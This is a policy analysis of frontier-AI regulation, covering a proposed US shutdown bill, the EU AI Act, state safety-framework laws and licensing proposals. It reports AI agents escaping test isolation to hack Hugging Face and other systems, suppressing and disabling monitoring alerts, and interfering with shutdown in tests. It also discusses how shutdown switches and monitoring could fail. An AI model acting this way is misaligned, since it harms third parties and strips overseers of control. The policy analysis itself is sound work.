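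Lieu's office also presents the bill as a response to the events of June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. According to Roll Call, the department acted after learning that researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. A newly discovered weakness is not a covered incident, so the bill probably would not have allowed an order in that case either. DHS would have had to wait until someone used the weakness to cause serious damage, or until the model did something on the list.

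Once DHS issues an order, the company must preserve the model's operating records and its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves) so that investigators can find out what went wrong. It must also notify users and confirm to DHS that it has complied. The company has 48 hours to ask DHS for reconsideration and 60 days to ask a federal appeals court for review. A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order, and it counts as denied if DHS does not answer within five days.

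### What the penalties would achieve

A company without the required capability would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. The penalty for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day. Before imposing a penalty, DHS would have to hold a hearing and weigh factors such as the gravity of the violation and the company's good faith.

These sums are large for the smallest company the bill covers, which earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day. A $20 million fine for each day of defiance would take about two weeks' revenue. A company that earns $10 billion a year from its system, or about $27 million a day, would lose more revenue each day by obeying the order than the maximum daily fine for defying it. The lost revenue equals the fine at annual revenue of $7.3 billion. This comparison leaves out the running costs that a shutdown saves and the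 damage that open defiance would do to the company's reputation.

Fines alone might therefore not make the largest developers comply, but DHS could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to intervene. A company that ignored a court order would risk being held in contempt, which is much more serious than a fixed daily fine.

A clause on compliance could weaken both penalties. The bill does not count a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a fault that an engineer finds during a routine check, but the clause applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. On its face, a company whose switch failed during an emergency because of a technical defect would owe nothing if it repaired the switch within that time.

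### Hosted models and copies held by customers

Most people use frontier models as hosted services, sending requests over the internet to computers that the developer owns or rents. To stop a model, the developer can refuse new requests, cancel those in progress and switch off the programs running it. Anthropic showed in June 2026 that a developer can cut off a widely used model. The Commerce Department had restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic told customers that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" and suspended access for everyone, as Roll Call reports. Anthropic restored access later that month.

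The same episode suggests that a total shutdown may be easier than a selective one. The bill would require companies to be able to suspend a particular user or pattern of use. A company can close an account in seconds, but a determined attacker can open another. A company that cannot tell which of its customers are foreign may also struggle to tell which of many similar requests come from one group of hackers. Without good selective controls, a company would have to choose between doing too little and cutting off hospitals and banks along with the attacker.

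Cutting off customers also leaves the developer's own copies running. Its staff may be using the model to write code or run experiments, and the Hugging Face attack came from internal copies like these. The bill requires the ability to stop inference as well as to cut off users' access, which suggests that a covered company would need to be able to stop internal copies too. Even that might not undo everything an agent had started, because an ordinary program it has set up on someone else's server will keep running after the model stops.

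A bank or defence ministry that does not want a hosted service might pay for a copy of a model to run on its own machines, perhaps on a network with no outside connection. The developer could keep the ability to shut down such a copy by supplying it with software that stops running unless the developer reauthorises it every day. This would work on a connected network, but on an isolated one someone would have to deliver the authorisation by hand, and a shutdown order could take as long as the interval between deliveries to take effect.

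Customers would have good reasons to dislike this arrangement. A hospital would not want its systems to fail because of a fault in the developer's authorisation server, and a foreign government might not accept a switch that the US government could order an American company to use. A remote switch would also be a tempting target for hackers. The bill does not distinguish between copies that the developer runs and copies that customers run, so CISA would have to decide whether a customer's contractual duty to switch off on request was enough. It probably would be enough if the customer was reliable and the problem developed slowly.

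### Openly released weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, alter them and run them on their own computers. The developer can take down its web page and close its hosted version, but it cannot shut down the downloaded copies. It also cannot build in a lasting shutdown switch, because anyone who has the weights can remove any software that came with them.

Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, called them "a difficult problem", and left open adding them to an alert system later. The bill's text supports this only in part. Only downloaded copies are clearly beyond the reach of the shutdown duty in practice. The bill does not exempt open weights, and it requires CISA to consider how developers make weights available. A developer that releases weights and also earns $500 million from a hosted version would have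 to be able to shut down the hosted version. A cloud company that earned as much by hosting a free model trained by someone else would have the same duty, if the training had cost enough.

CISA could read the duty strictly and apply it to every copy of a covered system. Nobody could comply after publishing weights, so large companies would have to stop publishing them. The shutdown rule would then amount to a ban on open release, without any debate about whether such a ban is wise. California legislators avoided this in the vetoed SB 1047 by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. That limit is workable, but it exempts the copies that would be hardest to stop in an emergency.

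How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Lieu's office noted in August that Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 were quickly catching up with American frontier models. If an open model a few months behind the frontier can carry out a serious cyberattack, a shutdown duty on hosted models delays such attacks by those few months. Software companies could still use that time to repair the weaknesses that a closed model had revealed.

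A government can do more about an openly released model before its release than after. The European Union has acted before release on a different harm. Since 2 December 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, has prohibited putting on the market a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reflect the state of the art and withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". What a provider must do about misuse after release depends partly on how it distributed the system, and the regulation gives open-source release as an example.

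This approach requires only measures that the developer of an open model can take, such as removing harmful material from the training data and testing the model before publishing it. It could not guarantee safety against someone with the skill to retrain the model. Legislators may be able to accept that risk for an image generator. But if a model could help to make a biological weapon, one skilled person might be enough to cause the harm, so legislators would have to consider whether to allow its release at all.

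### How an inspector could check the switch

The bill would require DHS to verify any shutdown it has ordered, through an audit, operating records, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. It provides for no routine test beforehand. CISA could investigate and demand documents under its general powers, and it might write a testing duty into its rule, but the bill would not require it to check whether a switch works before an emergency.

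A useful inspection would begin with a list of every place where the model runs, including the copies used by the developer's own staff and those on rented machines. A switch that stops 95% of the copies could still fail at its purpose. The inspector would then watch a drill in which an employee with the authority to stop the model gives the command without warning, on a small part of the live service, and would measure the time until the last copy stops. The bill sets no maximum time, so CISA would have to choose one. A shutdown that takes minutes might be acceptable for a chatbot but not for hundreds of agents breaking into other companies' computers.

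Like the airbag test, such a drill may not match the conditions of a real emergency. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office notes that in controlled tests, advanced models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A drill that succeeds on a model answering customers' questions does not prove that the switch would work on a model resisting shutdown. An inspector would therefore need to check that the model has no access to the switch, the systems that carry out the shutdown or the records that show whether it worked. This check becomes harder as developers let AI agents run more of their computers.

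Someone also has to know that there is a reason to use the switch. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only after the attack was over, so even a perfect switch would not have stopped it early. The bill's 15-day reporting period would not have helped either, because it begins only when the company becomes aware of an incident. Monitoring that could have alerted the company on the first day might have prevented more harm than a faster shutdown. The bill does not require such monitoring, but European law does for a different group of systems.

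### The design duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its most detailed design duties on "high-risk" systems, a category defined mainly by what a system is for. It covers systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as identifying people by their faces, sorting job applications, assessing creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure. It also covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. A frontier model is not high-risk merely because it is powerful, and the act sets separate duties for general-purpose models. A recruitment tool built on such a model is high-risk and must meet the design requirements, but OpenAI's internal prototype would not have had to.

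The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse its decisions. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state".

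Those last words deal with a problem that the American bill leaves to CISA. A chatbot is safe once it stops, but a system controlling a crane or balancing an electricity grid may be more dangerous if it stops abruptly than if it keeps going, so its designers have to work out in advance how it can stop without causing an accident.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border work where it would be disproportionate.

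The duty is only partly a design requirement. The provider may build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. A recruitment tool might therefore comply partly through an instruction that a manager should review every rejection. The tool's designer cannot control whether the manager reads the applications carefully or approves the rejections without reading them.

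Article 15 adds that high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Accuracy means that the system's output is correct often enough for its purpose, and the provider must state the level in the instructions. Robustness means that the system keeps working despite errors and unexpected conditions, if necessary by switching to a backup. Cybersecurity includes protection against attacks specific to AI, in which someone corrupts the training data or crafts an input to cause a mistake. The act sets no numerical threshold for any of these. A single figure would be wrong for nearly all systems, since an error rate tolerable in a tool that sorts applications could be fatal in one that controls a surgical robot.

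### Who assesses European systems, and from when

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the act's requirements. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* sets out two procedures. In one, called internal control, the provider checks its own system. In the other, a notified body (an independent organisation approved by a national authority) examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body also monitors the quality management system after approving it.

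Most AI systems for sensitive uses are never assessed by a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control for every category in Annex III except biometrics. So the company that makes a recruitment tool decides for itself whether the tool's oversight features are good enough, and public authorities review that decision later, if at all. Providers of biometric systems may also assess their own systems if they fully apply official technical standards, but they need a notified body if those standards do not exist. AI in regulated products generally goes through whatever assessment the product already needs.

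These duties are not yet in force. They were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses and a year later for regulated products, but the 2026 amendments to the act postponed both dates.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | Provider if it fully applies official standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
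| Other sensitive uses in Annex III | Provider | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | As existing product law provides | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | As the EU's machinery law provides | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028, through new rules under that law |

The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards defining "appropriate" accuracy or "effective" oversight in practice were unfinished. If a system conforms to an official European standard, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirement. According to European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations for these documents in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality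 management. Member states had also been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

Systems already on sale get a further concession. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the new date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This spares companies from re-examining old products, but it also gives them a reason to rush a system onto the market in November 2027 and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make it safer.

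### Whether design rules freeze the technology

Critics of design requirements object that legislators are prescribing features for a technology that engineers do not yet understand. A rule written for the AI systems of 2024 might require pointless features in those of 2028, or rule out a safer design that no one had thought of when it was written. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the recent amendments are "more cosmetic than real", because they postpone the demands without reducing them.

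Legislators can avoid much of this by specifying a function and leaving the method open. The EU act accepts a stop button "or a similar procedure", and the Kill Switch Act requires a company to be able to stop inference but does not specify a mechanism. Lieu compares the bill to crash testing for cars and says it would not slow model development. This is fairly convincing for hosted models, because a developer that controls its own servers would mostly have to organise and test abilities it already has, and future models will presumably still need to be switched off at times. It is less convincing for a company that wants to publish its weights or sell copies to run on isolated networks, since a strict shutdown duty would limit its design choices even if the law named no mechanism.

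A law that names only a function also leaves some of the difficulty for later. European legislators kept their requirements general, so companies needed standards to know how to meet them. The standards bodies have spent more than three years on the details. Once a standard exists, most companies will follow it because doing so brings the presumption of conformity, and a particular method can become compulsory in practice although the law never mentions it. The Kill Switch Act would reduce that risk by making CISA renew its rule every year, but the first version would be due in 90 days, and the European experience suggests that this is far too little time to work out how to test a shutdown properly.

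In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Lieu was pressing for a vote before the session ended. If that fails, he can try again in January, when he will have more power as chair of the House Democrats' caucus. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that President Trump threatened before the election to veto whatever they passed.

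## Requirements on the developer's safety process

A government that cannot specify what makes an AI system safe can still require its developer to work that out, then write and follow a safety plan. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call this approach management-based regulation. The government chooses the subjects the plan must cover and checks that the plan exists and, in most versions, that the company follows it.

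American meat inspection is an example of this approach. Inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) required meat and poultry plants to adopt a planning system called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A plant lists what could contaminate its food at each step, picks the steps where it can control the danger, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It then monitors whether it meets those limits, keeps records, and corrects the process when something goes wrong. The department does not approve the plan in advance, but its inspectors can read the plan and the records, take samples, and find the plant in violation if the plan is inadequate.

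### When a planning rule makes sense

Coglianese and Lazer recommend this approach when two other kinds of rule would work badly. A regulator can set limits on results that it can measure easily, such as emissions from a chimney, and it can prescribe equipment if companies are alike and their technology is stable. Neither kind of rule suits chemical safety, because accidents are too rare for a regulator to judge a plant by its record, and the two federal planning rules cover more than 15,000 and 25,000 very different facilities.

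Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition, because measuring safety by counting catastrophes would be unacceptable. It meets the second for a different reason than the chemical industry does. The few developers build similar systems, but the technology changes so quickly that a prescribed safeguard could soon be out of date. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends starting with broad principles and close oversight, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. The paper assumes that regulators currently lack expertise and information, but that they can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.

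A government must also decide whether to make companies plan, make them carry out their plans, or both. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a company that sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. But there may also be a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would force the company to spend $2 million on it. The expected cost of $200,000 then exceeds the expected gain, so the company prefers not to plan. If a government enforces plans but leaves companies free not to write them, fewer companies may therefore plan.

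A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires facilities to make a plan but not to carry it out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified, and the state encourages projects that make economic sense for the company. AI developers might likewise need no order to fix a security flaw that exposes their trade secrets, but they have less reason to delay a profitable release that endangers strangers. The government has to enforce both planning and action where a company gains from neither, which Coglianese and Lazer think is the most common case.

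### Evidence from food and chemical plants

After the meat and poultry rules took effect, *Salmonella* contamination fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, though part of that fall may have come before the first of the two federal planning rules in 1992. Coglianese and Lazer, who collected these figures, warn that the figures do not control for other causes. Massachusetts reported an 87% drop in toxic emissions during the 1990s, but many other New England states without a comparable law also beat the national average.

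The USDA Economic Research Service estimated that process regulations accounted for about a third of the reduction in samples containing *Salmonella* at meat and poultry plants, and that actions managers chose themselves accounted for two-thirds. This may understate the effect of the rules, because a duty to plan can prompt managers to take actions that no rule specifies.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provides better evidence. It compares manufacturing plants in the 14 states that adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s with plants in states that did not. Among roughly 31,000 plants, toxic releases fell more at those under the rules, which were also more likely to cut pollution at its source. However, the plants reported their own releases, and Bennear recognised that the rules might also affect how many chemicals they reported.

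Compliance was poor even where results improved. USDA examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44, of which 42 had incomplete hazard analyses. USDA inspectors worked permanently at the plants it regulated, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said that reviewing all the plans in their areas could take up to five more years. The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors once a year. In about half of those visits, the production line under inspection was not running, so inspectors could check only the paperwork.

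The 47 plants were less than 1% of the total and may not have been typical. Still, the figures suggest that incomplete plans can do some good, and that a regulator can miss weaknesses in written plans even with an inspector in every plant. Frontier AI would need far fewer inspectors, but they would have to judge plans for controlling systems that nobody has operated before.

### The California, New York and Illinois laws

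American states have applied this approach to frontier developers since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as less strict than SB 1047, the vetoed bill that preceded it. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies and how it uses outside assessors. The developer chooses the danger thresholds and the safeguards itself.

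The developer must comply with the framework and review it at least once a year. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

New York and Illinois have adopted much of this model. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that both give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. In Illinois the 72 hours start when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California and Illinois also require developers to alert the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

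| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Over 10²⁶ training operations |
| Companies with the full duties | Over $500 million annual revenue | Over $500 million annual revenue | Over $500 million annual revenue |
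| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Advocates also sought audit requirements in California and New York, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that legislators dropped them from both laws. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology distributor, the Illinois auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and an audit summary and a redacted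 report must be published within 30 days. The developer must keep the full report for the life of the model plus five years.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Coglianese and Lazer point out that this gives auditors a reason to be a little lenient to please their clients, so the government has to watch the auditor as well as the company. Even a strict auditor would examine only whether the developer complied with its own framework. *The Evolution of Listeria Control in Food Safety*, an opinion article in Food Safety Magazine, describes a similar problem with private audits of food plants. It argues that these audits establish that safety programmes exist without measuring whether they work, and that a plant with an excellent rating may not produce safe food.

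### From a published framework to a penalty

Suppose a large developer in California publishes a framework promising that models will have no internet access while being tested for hacking ability. During a test, an engineer opens a connection to download some software, and the model uses it to break into another company's servers, causing $50 million of damage.

The developer has broken its framework. It could owe up to $1 million, depending on the violation's severity, under the penalty clause in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. It could have owed a penalty, though probably a smaller one, even if the model had never found the open route. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and would first have to learn of the violation, perhaps from an employee using the law's whistleblower protections. Late amendments to the bill removed contractors from those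 protections.

An incident report might not reveal it either, because the developer might not have to file one. SB 53 requires reports only of a "critical safety incident", which it defines in four ways:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage
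- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A break-in that costs $50 million and injures nobody would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments limited some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The same amendments reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is about 18 hours' revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million a year, and less than an hour's for one with $10 billion.

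The Hugging Face attack is just as hard to classify. It caused no reported injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet, but doing so does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone. A later disclosure fits the fourth category better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

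If the July attack was reportable, OpenAI had until 4 August to file, counting from the day it traced the attack to its agents. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, but a public announcement does not replace a report to the state. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. Until then, the public has little way of knowing how often developers report incidents or whether they meet the deadline.

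California sued OpenAI in November 2026, mainly under laws older and broader than SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and neither Xinhua nor Boone mentions a claim under SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of making misleading public statements about safety. It alleges that the company admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had made only 27 of them public. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

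The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. It could be much higher if the court counted each misleading statement or each customer misled. The other remedies may matter more. The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to take any profits from the alleged violations, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

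### European duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act imposes a stronger version of these duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for risks from the most capable models that could affect the whole European market. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and mitigate its systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model and its hardware against attack.

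An important difference from SB 53 is that the act requires providers to reduce risk. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to safeguards and follow that description. A provider in Europe that fully followed a weak plan could still be breaking the law. Officials there must decide how much risk reduction is enough, which is harder than checking whether a developer followed its plan.

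The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the act's requirements. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and to report a model's risks to the Commission's AI Office before releasing the model. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

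Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk and have a model withdrawn. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

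The first test of these powers may come soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The outcome may depend on Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If that exemption covers these tests, Europe's heavier fines will not apply. SB 53, by contrast, expressly covers a developer's internal use of its models.

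### Whether a company can comply with a weak plan

A developer can fully comply with SB 53 under a framework that requires little of it. The law even gives developers a reason to write such a framework, since each specific promise is one they could later be found to have broken. An Attorney General could easily prove that a model had a route to the internet when the framework promised none, but would find it much harder to prove that the developer failed to take "appropriate" steps to isolate the model.

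The developer can also weaken its framework later. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one. The developer may also leave a danger out of its framework altogether. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies gain little by listing hazards that inspectors would not find, especially hazards that are expensive to fix. Planning rules rely on companies knowing more about their hazards than regulators do, but a company can most easily hide the hazards that only it can see.

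Defenders of the laws can point out that a published framework binds the company. The law firm Davis Polk stresses that SB 53 requires a developer to carry out the practices it describes, not just disclose them. Publication also lets outsiders compare companies' promises, which the Massachusetts chemicals law prevented by keeping plans confidential. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This defence works well when a company has broken a clear promise, but it doesn't address safety practices the company never promised to follow.

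Governments could tighten the rules as they learn what a good plan contains. States have already started, with shorter reporting deadlines in New York and Illinois, higher fines for repeated violations and audits in Illinois. But in California, the legislature would have to make such changes itself. The annual review of SB 53 covers only the definitions of the models and developers it applies to, not what a framework must contain. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, has no power under the law to set minimum safeguards.

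USDA added limits on *Salmonella* to its planning rules for meat, but in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the limits exceeded the department's authority, partly because they counted bacteria already on the meat when it arrived at the plant. A legislature that expects to tighten planning rules later could avoid some of this legal risk by giving an agency the power to do so from the start.

A law could also require an official to approve each company's safety plan before the company uses it. Canada does this for fish processors, while the United States, which has fewer resources for inspecting them, reviews their plans only after they are in use. There are so few frontier developers that reading every framework would cost little. But none of the three states requires approval, and approval would add little if the official could not tell a strong framework from a weak one.

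## Licensing: permission before training or release

Under licensing, an official examines the company, its training plans or the finished model, and the developer has to wait until the official gives permission. A law that made officials approve a developer's safety plan would not require them to examine the model.

That default separates a licence from a blocking power, and the United States has used both to regulate drugs. *Certified Safe* describes how, in 1937, a drug company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for strep throat, after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but a company could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

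In 1960 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. At the time, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Each time Kelsey found the application incomplete, the 60 days restarted. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, in thousands of children abroad and 17 in the United States. A less stubborn reviewer could have let it onto the American market by missing the deadline. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, and to show that it worked as well as that it was safe.

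### Licensing a company, a training run or a release

A company licence works like a banking licence. Officials review the applicant's security, staff and procedures, and can close the business if it breaks the licence's conditions. Licensing companies suits dangers that come from carelessness across an organisation, but a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model.

A licence to release covers one finished model, as drug approval covers one drug. Regulators have the most evidence at this stage, because people can test the finished model. But by then thieves may have stolen it, or the developer's own staff may have been using it for months. Some models may never be released, because their developers keep them for internal research.

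A developer could be required to get a license before training a model. American law already requires permission for some hazardous research. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may fly it, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, assess their security and accept inspections. Licensing a training run is difficult because the official has to judge a model that does not exist yet.

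| What the licence covers | What the official examines | Similar licence elsewhere | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Security, staff and procedures | Banking | A dangerous model from a careful company |
| The training run | Planned size, forecast abilities, security | Experimental aircraft | Abilities that nobody forecast |
| The release | The finished model and its safeguards | Prescription drugs | Theft and internal use before release |

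### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought the idea to wide attention on 16 May 2023. He told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. In September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a short legislative framework. It would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body, on condition that they managed risks, tested models before release and reported incidents.

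Policy researchers who examined licensing that year were more cautious. They thought it was justified only for activities that might cause large-scale harm, and only where milder rules looked inadequate. They also wanted safety standards, reliable tests and expert officials to be in place first. *Certified Safe* largely agreed a year later. It set out a full approval system modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, but urged governments and developers to improve their tests and start defining what makes a model ready for release, so that the system could work when needed.

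In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have let the Commerce Department forbid the release of an AI model. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. Industry support for licensing was fading. In May 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

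The idea of requiring government permission returned in the autumn of 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft from Senate negotiators that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The Ban Superintelligence Act, promoted by Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would go much further. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, explains that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits to work on "advanced" AI, define that term itself, and have complete access to the companies' computers and buildings.

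Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. A news release carried by Targeted News Service presents it as oversight for "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, it would create a full licensing regime with four main features:

- a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model
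- a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system of evaluations
- independent verification organisations, rather than government staff, would do the testing
- stronger state laws would stay in force

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (September 2026) called independent monitors working inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. The SAFE AI Act, a House draft from the same week, would use government testers instead.

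Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But the administration's Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement, and the Center for American Progress describes the framework for frontier models that officials reportedly finished in August as voluntary and unpublished. Still, the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to restrict two Anthropic models, so developers already had reason to worry about releasing a model that officials disliked.

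### From application to revocation

*Certified Safe* and the U.S. Senate bill of 2024 are detailed enough to follow a model through each system.

Both proposals first use training compute to decide what they cover. Under *Certified Safe*, a company enters the process as soon as it plans a training run above a large compute threshold. The Senate bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if people in the United States can use them and they are either general-purpose or designed for work in fields such as biology or cybersecurity. It also requires owners of very large data centres to report the centres' locations, which would help officials notice undeclared training runs. The smallest data centre covered could in theory perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

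Under *Certified Safe*, an applicant must then obtain a Training Authorization. The applicant describes the model, gives a timetable, forecasts how the model's abilities will develop and shows that the agreed security measures work. Officials monitor the training and can compare the forecasts with tests on copies of the model saved along the way. If the model is already much more capable than its developer predicted, that is a reason to pause and investigate, even if it has done nothing dangerous.

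The Senate bill does not require developers to get permission to train a model. A developer must follow federal standards on security and red-teaming and report to the Commerce Department on how it does so, but it must submit a model's test results only when it wants to provide the model to people outside the company. OpenAI would not have needed permission under the bill to run the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

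*Certified Safe* proposes gathering evidence by having the regulator and developer list requirements for the particular model while it trains and design experiments to test each one. The developer runs the experiments afterwards and the regulator checks them. The Senate bill instead has the Commerce Department design an evaluation for all developers to run on their own models. It would cover only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and would measure how much the model adds to what a person could do without it, so a chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook would show very little effect even if its answers looked alarming.

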